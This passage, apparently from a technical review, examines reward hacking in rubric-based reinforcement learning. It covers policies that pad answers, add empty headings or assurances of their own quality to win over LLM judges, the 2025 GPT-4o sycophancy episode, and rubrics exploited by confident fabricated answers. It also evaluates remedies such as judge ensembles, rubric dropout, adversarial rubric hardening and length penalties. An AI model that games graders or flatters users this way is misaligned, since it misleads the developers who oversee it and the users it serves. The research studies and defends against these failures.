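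Some developers guard against these habits from the start. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes training that combines programmatic rewards with a rubric reward based on the model's evaluation of its own outputs. According to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), Moonshot first prepared the model to judge using public and in-house preference data. For subjective tasks such as creative writing, the model then compared pairs of its own answers. The cloud company DigitalOcean lists the rubric's values, including clarity and conversational fluency, and its rules, including "no initial praise" and "no justification".

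These rules match the two habits in Huang and colleagues' report. Moonshot's developers may have seen the habits in their own runs or only expected them, so the rules are only weak evidence that the habits occurred. If the judge applies the rule against justification broadly, an answer that explains why a medical claim is uncertain might lose to one that states the claim flatly.

### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a particular reward led the company's released models to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company noticed only because a safety researcher had come across a few of these words and asked colleagues to include them in a check for verbal tics.

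The increase grew with GPT-5.4. At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Per response, goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as common with this personality as without it.

The personality's instructions called for playful language, which could explain part of the difference. OpenAI therefore compared answers to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with the creature words and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. If the creature words had made no difference to the reward, the figure should have been near 50%. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the bonus, but in theory even a small one can make a habit more common if training applies it consistently.

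OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written with the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins also rose by nearly the same proportion in conversations without those instructions. This fits Yue and Vance's finding that habits of form carry over to new questions much more readily than judgments about single answers.

A habit can also persist after the reward is gone, because developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for other models to imitate. OpenAI searched the examples it had used for GPT-5.5 and found many with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. Someone who studied only GPT-5.5 and its current rewards might never have found the source.

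This is the best-documented link between a reward and a stylistic habit in a released model, but it isn't proof, because OpenAI doesn't report training a second copy without the reward. OpenAI also doesn't say how it calculated the reward, which could have come from a prompted judge, a reward model trained on human choices or some other scorer. The case therefore shows what a reward for style can do, but it isn't evidence about judges in particular.

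The "goblin" case is also not typical, because the word is rare, easy to search for, and funny enough to attract attention. A slight increase in words such as "crucial" would be much harder to notice and trace, because there are many ordinary reasons to use them.

### Flattery learned from users

Rewards based on human feedback can also distort a model's style. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

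In one update, OpenAI added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that a flattering answer scores 0.10 lower than an honest one on the main reward, but 0.30 higher on user ratings. If the main reward has a weight of 0.9 and the ratings have 0.1, flattery changes the total by

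$$0.9 \times (-0.10) + 0.1 \times 0.30 = -0.06$$

With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the change is +0.02, and training begins to favour flattery. Neither reward has changed, only their relative weight.

OpenAI's checks before release included no test specifically for sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users and released the update.

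In this episode, unlike the cases with model judges, the reward that OpenAI singled out came from people. A judge could have caused a similar problem, since prompted judges also favoured flattery in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests. A flattering model is therefore not evidence of training with a judge, and replacing judges with human ratings would not reliably prevent flattery.

### Em dashes and markdown

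Many readers associate chat models with frequent em dashes, bullet points and bold type. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) measured these habits in 12 models from five companies. Each model wrote 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, some without restrictions and some with an instruction to write only prose, without markdown. Most models wrote ten of each. The table gives the rates per 1,000 words for seven of the models.

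| Model | Em dashes, no restrictions | Em dashes, markdown forbidden | Markdown features, no restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 | 6.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 | 1.47 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 | 5.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words, ranging from 0.33 to 17.12. Even GPT-4.1's rate was within that range, so a high rate alone doesn't show that a model wrote a text. The instruction removed nearly all markdown from every model's output, but GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 kept most of their em dashes. In a further test that explicitly prohibited em dashes, GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per 1,000 words.

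Freeburg proposes that both habits begin with the training text. Much of the well-organised writing on the web is in markdown, where dashes and similar marks separate units of text. A model that learns this structure may use em dashes for the same purpose in prose, and later training strengthens or weakens the tendency.

The measurements modestly support this idea. Across all 12 models, the unrestricted rates of em dashes and markdown correlate at about 0.57, but there are clear exceptions, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which used many em dashes and little markdown. Freeburg discusses two other explanations: that models picked up em dashes from digitised nineteenth-century books, and that raters reward em dashes because they make prose sound educated.

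The most direct evidence on later training comes from Llama 3.1 8B, because Meta has published the model from both before and after that training. The earlier version produced four em dashes and 28 markdown features in 8,186 words, while the later one produced no em dashes and five markdown features in 9,241 words. Four em dashes are too few to support much of a conclusion, but markdown clearly fell, so later training in this family reduced the formatting that judges supposedly encourage.

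OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek may have done the opposite, as Freeburg argues, but the study has no earlier versions of their models for comparison. The companies also differ in their training text, sample answers and reward methods. Freeburg notes that the paper uses "RLHF" as shorthand for all of these later steps. The study therefore can't separate the influence of human raters from that of model judges, or either from the developers' own decisions. As an example of one such decision, Freeburg cites a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes in response to users' preferences.

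Soumik's test of judges included five of the models, so their preferences as judges can be compared with what they write. A positive score means a preference for markdown.

| Model | Preference for markdown as a judge (Soumik) | Markdown features per 1,000 words as a writer (Freeburg) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 1.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 6.15 |
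| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 5.38 |

A model's preferences as a judge are a poor guide to its own style. The two Gemini models strongly preferred markdown but rarely used it in essays, while GPT-4o had almost no preference and used a lot of it. These results don't rule out an effect of judges on formatting, because a developer may train a model with a different judge, and essays call for less formatting than many other requests.

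### Style on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards provide another incentive. Because people's votes decide the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a developer can improve a model's rank by giving voters a form they like. A leaderboard can estimate this effect by extending the length regression described earlier:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \beta_1\Delta_{\text{length}} + \beta_2\Delta_{\text{headings}} + \beta_3\Delta_{\text{lists}} + \beta_4\Delta_{\text{bold}}$$

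P is now the probability that model A's answer beats model B's. As before, θ is a model's strength when the answers have the same form, and each β is the effect of one difference between the answers. If a model falls in the ranking after this adjustment, part of its original position came from style, or from something that tends to go with it. As with length alone, the adjustment also removes credit for headings and lists that make an answer more useful.

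The coefficients measure voters' preferences, so they can show that style affected a ranking but not how a model learned that style. Training on human votes and training with a judge that favors lists could both produce the same heavily formatted answers, and the regression would not distinguish the two cases.

### How much of the style comes from judges

Training with a judge is the most likely cause of answers that include assurances of their own quality. Such assurances have appeared in several training runs with rubric rewards, and changing the judge or its criteria reduced them in one of those runs. They are also of very little use to readers. When they appear in a released model's answers, it is reasonable to suspect training with a judge, though the model could also have learned them by imitating another model's answers.

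Judging by the timing, rubric rewards were probably not the original cause of models' em dashes and markdown. Freeburg dates complaints about em dashes to the period after late 2022, when chat models became widely available. Prompt-specific rubrics became a training reward only in 2025. Later judges may have strengthened both habits, but GPT-5.4's essays contain no markdown and few em dashes, which suggests that a developer can also reduce them.

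Human and model preferences are also hard to separate in principle, because judges learned some of their preferences from people. A judge that rewards lists may be passing on a human preference, perhaps in exaggerated form. A model can also copy the style of answers that an earlier judge rewarded, without being trained by that judge.

No one has published an estimate of how much of today's model style comes from judges. To estimate this, a developer would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether a judge contributes to the reward, then count the same features in both. Based on the existing evidence, judges probably cause much of the self-assessment seen in rubric training. They may also strengthen some formatting habits, though they probably didn't start the most familiar ones.

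## Trials of remedies: several judges, changing rubrics and penalties

A stronger training judge gives less undeserved credit, as the runs with gpt-oss-120b showed, but it costs more and can still accurately apply a poor rubric. Researchers have therefore tried combining several cheap judges, changing the rubric before or during training, and subtracting points for known bad habits. To compare these remedies, we need to know what each one changes, how much it improved the results, which model graded the improvement and what it cost.

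### Two judges instead of one

Panels of judges were first used for evaluation. In a 2024 study by Verga and others, a panel of smaller models that averaged its scores or took a vote evaluated answers better than one large judge, and with less of the bias peculiar to a single model (cited in Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026, *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, not Soumik's similarly titled paper). In training, a panel might also be harder for a policy to mislead, because a trick has to work on more than one judge.

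Liu and colleagues tested this with the medical and scientific questions from Rubrics as Rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO for 100 steps, using 8 answers per prompt and no KL penalty. The judge read the whole rubric and returned one rating. The table shows the trained policies' scores on the English part of HealthBench, where the untrained model scored 25.7. GPT-4o-mini graded all the policies, and GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another developer, regraded most of them.

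| Training judge | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 29.6 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 30.9 | 29.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.2 | – |
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disputed answers dropped | 34.7 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 33.0 | – |
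| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disputed answers dropped | 36.4 | 35.5 |

With the same rubrics, the score varied by 4.3 points across the five judges in the main comparison (all the single judges except GPT-4o). Averaging Gemini's and DeepSeek's ratings gave a result between those from using each judge alone, so a developer who knew which judge was better should have used only that one.

The method that did best, called RaRE, makes two changes to the plain average. The first uses the probabilities that a judge assigns to each rating from 1 to 5, instead of only the rating it prints. If p(k) is the probability of rating k, the expected rating E, its variance V and the judge's confidence c are

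$$E=\sum_{k=1}^{5}k\,p(k),\qquad V=\sum_{k=1}^{5}(k-E)^2\,p(k),\qquad c=\frac{1}{1+V}$$

The reward is the average of the two expected ratings, weighted by confidence and divided by 5. Suppose one judge is certain that an answer deserves a 4, while the second is split evenly between 2 and 4. The second judge has an expected rating of 3, a variance of 1 and a confidence of 0.5, so the combined rating is 3.67 instead of the unweighted average of 3.5.

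The second change deals with disputed answers. If the two ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale's range (30% for the medical questions, or 1.2 points), the answer receives the average reward of the undisputed answers in its group. Its advantage is then zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

One disputed answer concerned a child who refuses to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required a statement that the refusal should not be overridden, but the answer concluded that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini gave the answer an expected rating of 4.99, and a newer DeepSeek model gave it 1.96. Weighting by confidence can't correct this case, because GPT-4o-mini put almost all its probability on a rating of 5.

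GPT-4o-mini was nearly always the more lenient judge in such disputes. In four additional runs with this pair of judges, the rule dropped about a quarter of 25,600 answers, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of those it dropped. The rule therefore works mainly as a check on a lenient judge. Taking the lower of the two ratings would discourage these answers instead of dropping them, but Liu and colleagues don't report a run that did so.

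### How solid the gain is

GPT-4o-mini was a judge in both the best run and the evaluation, so its grades may have favored that run. RaRE's lead over the best single judge was 2.5 points when GPT-4o-mini graded the answers and 2.3 points when GLM-5.3-Flash regraded them. The policy trained with GPT-4o scored 5 points lower under GLM-5.3-Flash, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini had overrated a policy trained with a judge from its own model family.

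Variation between training runs is a more serious problem. The HealthBench confidence intervals in the paper reflect the choice of test prompts, not how much the result would change if the researchers repeated the training. The paper's tests of different thresholds suggest that this could be a lot. With Gemini and DeepSeek as judges, and 1,000 of the HealthBench prompts, the scores were:

| Threshold for dropping an answer | Share of answers dropped | Score |
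|---|---|---|
| No dropping | 0% | 31.4 |
| 0.35 | 2% | 27.3 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 33.0 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 30.1 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 25.1 |

Dropping 2% of answers lowered the score by 4 points, while dropping 5% raised it by almost 2, which is hard to explain. The judges gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, so a difference of two is 0.22 of the range and a difference of three is 0.33. Thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30 should therefore drop exactly the same answers, but the two runs ended 2.9 points apart, which is more than RaRE's lead.

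The results also depended heavily on the details of the weighting. When Liu and colleagues measured confidence by the probability of the most likely rating instead of by variance, the score on the 1,000 prompts fell from 33.6 to 21.4, below the untrained model's score. A method this sensitive may need retuning for each new pair of judges.

On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, the researchers ran the training five times per setting. RaRE averaged 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%, a difference that isn't statistically significant. The case for RaRE therefore rests on HealthBench, where the gain held up under a different grader but the researchers haven't yet repeated the training.

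RaRE's judge calls cost $4.46 for a run of 6,400 answers, compared with $18.42 for GPT-4o and $0.99 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o trained a policy no better than GPT-4o-mini did, so the more useful comparison is with the cheaper model, and RaRE costs four and a half times as much. At these rates, judging the 921,600 answers in the earlier cost example would cost about $640 with RaRE and $140 with GPT-4o-mini alone. Calling the judges one after the other also roughly doubled the waiting time, from 1.0 to 2.1 seconds per batch, though a developer could call them at the same time.

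### Errors that judges share

A panel can only remove errors that its members don't share. Suppose each judge's error has a standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation ρ. The variance of the average error of K judges is then

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging two judges reduces the standard deviation by 13%, and even averaging an unlimited number would reduce it by only 29%. A bias that all the judges share doesn't shrink at all. If every judge adds 0.05 for bullet points, so does the average, and no rule for disputed answers will catch it because the judges don't disagree about it. This is a realistic worry, because four of the five judges in Soumik's study clearly preferred markdown.

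Under GRPO, averaging judges' scores can strengthen the effect of a bias the judges share. In the theory section's example, random noise in the scores held the average advantage of bulleted answers to +0.24. Averaging four judges with independent noise would halve that noise and raise the advantage to +0.45. Less noise also makes real differences in quality clearer, so the panel may still be worthwhile, but the policy learns the shared preference faster.

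Because of this limit, Yue and Vance's vote of five judges failed to protect correct answers about former capitals. The RaRE experiments may be another example. The untrained model scored 38.1 on HealthBench's 132 "emergent" questions, and Liu and colleagues found that all five single judges and both of their best ensembles produced policies that scored lower. The shared rubrics or training questions could also have caused the drop, but adding a judge didn't prevent it.

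Liu and colleagues point out that dropping disputed answers could remove the cases in which one judge correctly detects a safety problem that the other misses.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues kept a single judge and changed the rubric instead. Their method, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random share f of the criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. If m_j is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that drops out, the reward is

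$$\tilde r=\frac{\sum_j m_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j m_j w_j}$$

The method scores all answers in a group on the same criteria because GRPO compares them with each other. The judge still checks the full rubric in one call, so the method adds no cost.

Dropping criteria is meant to keep a policy from depending on a trick that satisfies one criterion, because that criterion will often be missing. Suppose one answer leads its group by 3 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of three criteria. When half the criteria are dropped at random, both leads average 1.5 points, but the first has a standard deviation of 1.5 and the second 0.87. The answer with the single strength therefore gets a more erratic signal.

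It isn't clear that this should prevent reward hacking. On average, training pushes the model toward the trick as much as before, apart from a scale factor that affects all answers equally, and erratic signals largely cancel out over hundreds of steps. This calculation leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which changes with the criteria. Yang and colleagues therefore present the argument as motivation, not as an established mechanism.

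Their experiments trained Qwen3 policies on RubricHub's medical and scientific prompts and tested them on different questions, from HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA, with claude-sonnet-4-6 as the reference judge. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy's medical score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined according to the reference judge, while its score from the training judge, gpt-4o-mini, kept rising to 72%. In science, the reference score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

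Answers from late in training help explain the decline. Yang and colleagues describe repeated headings and placeholder lists that satisfied criteria about structure but had little substance. In science, every late answer reached the length limit. At step 600 of the medical run, gpt-4o-mini marked 87.7% of the criteria as met, while the reference judge marked 48.7%.

The next table gives each policy's best reference score and its average over steps 400 to 600, in percent. The last two columns are for runs that dropped about half the criteria.

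| Policy and field | Peak, no dropout | Late average, no dropout | Peak, half dropped | Late average, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 28.8 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 63.4 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

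The late averages rose by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. With 8-billion-parameter policies, results improved most on criteria that need real content. In science, for example, the share of comparison criteria that the reference judge passed rose from 41.9% to 55.9%, while the share for giving examples rose only from 59.5% to 63.4%.

Stopping early would have helped much more than dropout. In all six rows, the peak without dropout is higher than the late average with it, by 10 points for the largest policy in science. A developer who stops at the peak gains little from dropout in medicine and perhaps 2 points in science at 8 billion parameters. Finding the peak requires a reference judge, but only for periodic checks, which cost far less than using it throughout training. Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't make these checks or might stop too late.

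Even the late gains are uncertain, because Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, which produced the 3-point gain. In the repeat run, its late average was 23.1 instead of 26.2, about the same as without dropout. The science gains are better supported because they are larger and appear at all three model sizes.

A rubric may also repeat a requirement. One on nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in toddlers, has criteria for the usual age range, the peak age and the exact interval for the peak age. If three criteria cover nearly the same requirement, dropping each criterion independently with a probability of one half removes all three only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole, so the requirement disappears half the time.

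Yang and colleagues report that Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout in all six combinations of model size and field, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain again depends on which runs are compared. It comes from the second run of each method on the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, whereas in the first runs ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points.

They also tried the opposite approach, giving more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differed. The late average was 27.0, below the 28.2 with the unmodified rubric. This was again a single run, but the result makes sense if the criteria that vary most are often the ones a policy is learning to exploit.

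### Revising rubrics during training

Dropout changes which criteria count but can't add one that the rubric's author forgot. Some methods therefore write new criteria as the policy changes. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rezaei and others (2025) compare the policy's answers with reference answers during training and turn the differences into criteria, and that Ding and others (2026) train a rubric writer alongside the policy.

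Motwani and colleagues achieved lasting gains on short fiction, which is encouraging, but their method also compares answers in pairs, so the gains may not be due entirely to the new criteria.

Revising the rubric adds calls to a rubric writer throughout training. It also makes the training reward harder to interpret, since a falling score may mean worse answers or a stricter rubric. GRPO still works when the rubric changes, as long as all answers in a group are scored on the same criteria. *Rubric Armor* also objects that these methods respond only to behaviour the policy has already shown.

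### Attacking a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* instead looks for weaknesses in the rubric before training begins. A language model drafts a rubric, then another call to the same model acts as an attacker and writes an answer that is meant to meet every criterion but fail the task. For example, if the draft for a geography question requires only that the answer name Paris as the capital of France, an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

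The attack succeeds if the judge passes the answer on every criterion and a quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms a serious fault. A repair step then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the faulty answer now loses points and a reviewer finds the valid criteria intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without a revision.

The researchers first checked the rubrics on nine sets of fixed answer pairs. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, the rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for the first drafts. The improvement didn't come from longer rubrics, since the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.4 to 4.7.

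Accuracy reached only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote an answer without deliberate faults. Asking a model to criticise its own rubric is therefore a weak substitute for having it write an answer that exploits the rubric.

The training experiment used GRPO with rubrics for 2,000 real user requests. It covered three policies and compared several ways of writing the rubrics. The hardened rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including those from the strongest competing method, ChasingTail, which refines rubrics by comparing good answers.

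| Rubrics used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, corrected for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 27.7 | 28.9 | 50.8 | 53.5 |
| First drafts | 32.9 | 30.2 | 52.0 | 54.1 |
| ChasingTail | 40.0 | 31.9 | 56.7 | 55.0 |
| Hardened | 39.6 | 33.6 | 56.7 | 56.6 |

The two better methods are level on the raw scores, and hardening leads by about 1.7 points after the corrections. But correcting for length removes most of the raw gain on AlpacaEval, reducing the improvement over the untrained policy from 11.9 points to 4.7. Hardened rubrics seem to weaken the incentive to write longer answers without removing it.

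GPT-4.1 graded these policies and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini supplied the rewards, so the two models may share preferences. The researchers also don't track a reference judge's score through training, which would show more directly whether hacking decreased. They do report gains on medical questions from HealthBench-Hard, whose physician-written rubrics were not used in training. The 7-billion-parameter policy's score rose from 28.9 to 32.2 on these questions, compared with 30.0 for ChasingTail's policy.

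The added computation is done once per prompt. A round with a successful attack needs at least six model calls, for the attack, its scoring, the quality check, the repair, the rescoring and the review. The judge scored about 48,000 answers in each training run. If each answer took one call, 24 calls per rubric would equal the total used for judging in one run. The added computation becomes a smaller share of the total if a developer reuses the rubrics in further runs.

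The same model, by default Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, attacks the rubric, judges the faults and makes the repairs. If it has learned a common medical myth, it won't count repeating the myth as a fault. As with panels of judges, separate roles don't help with errors that all of them share.

### Stress tests for generated rubrics

A developer can also attack finished rubrics to find out how often they fail. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this with 169 tasks that require a conclusion the supplied documents don't support. An honest answer has to explain that the evidence is missing or contradictory.

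One task asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no prevention trials and give no such figure. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave "0.0%" full credit on one criterion, reasoning that no trials meant no chance of prevention. An answer that gave this number scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, that the documents don't allow an estimate, scored 36.

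For each rubric, Claude Opus 5 reads the criteria and writes an answer designed to score well. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer alongside an honest one, and Opus 5 checks the first answer against a list of permitted and prohibited claims. The rubric counts as exploited if the dishonest answer scores at least as high as the honest one. Across 150 tasks, 8% of the rubrics written by Opus 5 were exploited, compared with 15% of those by GPT-5.5 and 26% of those by GPT-5.4-mini.

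On 45 difficult tasks, the lowest exploitation rate among the 11 models that wrote rubrics was 36%. Qin and colleagues chose these tasks because rubrics had already failed on them, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary prompts. But rubrics written to match the list of permitted claims were never exploited on the same tasks, which shows that a sound rubric was possible for every task, including those where the models failed to write one.

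The rates also depend heavily on how the final check decides whether an answer is dishonest. Qin and colleagues kept one set of 45 rubrics, the attacks and the scores fixed, and changed only the setup of that check. The exploitation rate was 33%, 76% or 67%, depending on the setup. A developer can use such a test to find and repair weak rubrics, but shouldn't rely much on the absolute rate.

The attacker can also see the rubric, an advantage a policy usually lacks. A policy has to find high-scoring answers by sampling, but it gets thousands of attempts, and any model readily states a number with confidence.

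### Length penalties

Hardening a rubric indirectly reduces the reward for padding, while a length penalty subtracts points for it. Liu and colleagues tried a length penalty after finding that their policies' answers had grown much longer. For most policies, the table gives one score from 1,000 prompts with answers limited to 1,024 tokens (roughly 4,000 characters) and another from all 3,931 English prompts with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The lengths come from the test with the shorter limit.

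| Training judge | Mean length (characters) | Answers of 4,000 characters or more | Score, short limit | Score, long limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 1,610 | 4.2% | 26.6 | 25.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3,016 | 16.3% | 31.0 | 29.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,869 | 42.9% | 29.6 | 33.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76.4% | 31.7 | 33.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4,742 | 97.0% | 20.8 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with length penalty | 1,815 | 0.2% | 31.4 | – |
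| GPT-4o-mini, with LoRA | 1,629 | 1.4% | 29.5 | – |

Training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge produced the longest answers, although it was the more accurate training judge in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Here it gave each answer a single overall rating, which leaves more room for a preference for length. But answers had also grown much longer when it checked one criterion at a time, so a judge can be accurate on criteria and still encourage long answers.

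With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the penalty cut the average length from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the score rose from 29.6 to 31.4. GPT-4o-mini also graded this comparison. The penalty is easy to compute and needs no extra judge calls.

Part of the gain may come from the length limit. Without the penalty, 43% of answers were about as long as the limit allows, and an answer that is cut off can't earn points for the missing part. With the longer limit, the policy trained without the penalty scored 33.9, but the paper doesn't report a score for the policy trained with it. The result shows that shorter answers can be as good when space is limited, but it doesn't show that the penalty does no harm when there is more room.

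The last row of the table shows a less direct way to shorten answers: LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. This seems to keep the policy closer to its starting behavior. LoRA kept answers short and barely changed the score when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, but it lowered the score from 33.0 to 29.5 with the Gemini and DeepSeek ensemble. It may therefore limit useful changes along with the extra length, much as a KL penalty does.

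### Criteria against known tricks

For habits other than length, developers can add a criterion that forbids the habit, as He and colleagues did for self-assessment. Such rules are easy to add once someone has noticed the habit, but the published evidence that they work doesn't include counts of how often the habit appeared before and after.

The effect of a criterion against self-praise depends largely on how it counts toward the reward. If it is added to a rubric of 30 equally weighted criteria, it makes up about 3% of the total. Suppose self-praise also leads the judge to pass two criteria that the answer doesn't meet. The answer then gains two points and loses one, so self-praise still raises its score.

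A veto avoids this problem. Huang and colleagues used one against compliments and self-praise, and the all-or-nothing reward used by He and colleagues acts as one. But vetoes also make the judge's mistakes more harmful. If the judge misclassifies an explanation of the evidence as self-praise, a good answer loses its entire reward.

A rule also covers only the behavior its author anticipated. A policy that can no longer write "this response meets all requirements" might instead end with a table of the requirements, so someone has to read the new answers to check for such substitutes.

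### When a penalty moves the problem

Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting one bias at a time generally has this weakness. Surface features tend to occur together, so a penalty on one also changes the reward for others. If two features were independent in the starting policy and their bonuses added up, removing one bonus would not change the share of the optimal policy's answers that had the other feature.

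A length penalty can unintentionally reward overconfidence, because hedges such as "I'm not certain, but" make an answer longer. Suppose half the starting policy's answers contain a hedge, each hedge adds 20 tokens, and a new penalty subtracts 0.001 per token, so that a hedge lowers the reward by 0.02. With a KL penalty weight of 0.02, the optimal policy's odds of hedging are the starting odds divided by e, and the share of hedged answers falls from 50% to 27%.

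Lamparth and colleagues observed a shift of this kind. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with three strengths of length penalty and four runs at each. The main score came from a conventional reward model rather than a judge with a rubric.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
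| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have considered the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty changed both.

Accuracy fell by 15 points, but the reason is less certain. Confidence rose by only 0.04, and nothing in the experiment shows that one change caused the other. Shorter answers may have left the model less room to work out the facts. If so, accuracy fell because the penalty was too strong, not because the pressure moved to a new feature, and the remedy would be to weaken the penalty.

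Their second argument is a proof that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that creates a new bias or lowers quality, even if the true quality of every answer is known. They keep the reward, the correction and the test answers the same and change only the starting policy. Training then succeeds from one starting policy and fails from another, although every score on the fixed answers is identical.

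Lamparth and colleagues applied a published method for removing length bias to five reward models. On AlpacaEval, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to different prompts were pooled. GRPO, however, compares answers to the same prompt. Among those, the four strongest models now gave shorter answers higher scores, and for three of them the bias was larger than before the correction.

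Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough to rule out these failures. Twelve measured a real improvement in the trained policy but did not measure what happened to other features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing the corrected reward by using it in a short training run, or to select the best of several answers, and then measuring quality together with length, confidence and sycophancy. They advise repeating the test with at least two starting policies.

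Liu and colleagues report the score and answer length for the GPT-4o-mini run with a length penalty, but not whether its answers became more confident. A rubric that asks for specific facts might prevent some of the damage seen on TriviaQA, because an answer that omits the facts loses points. It wouldn't preserve hedges unless a criterion asked for them.
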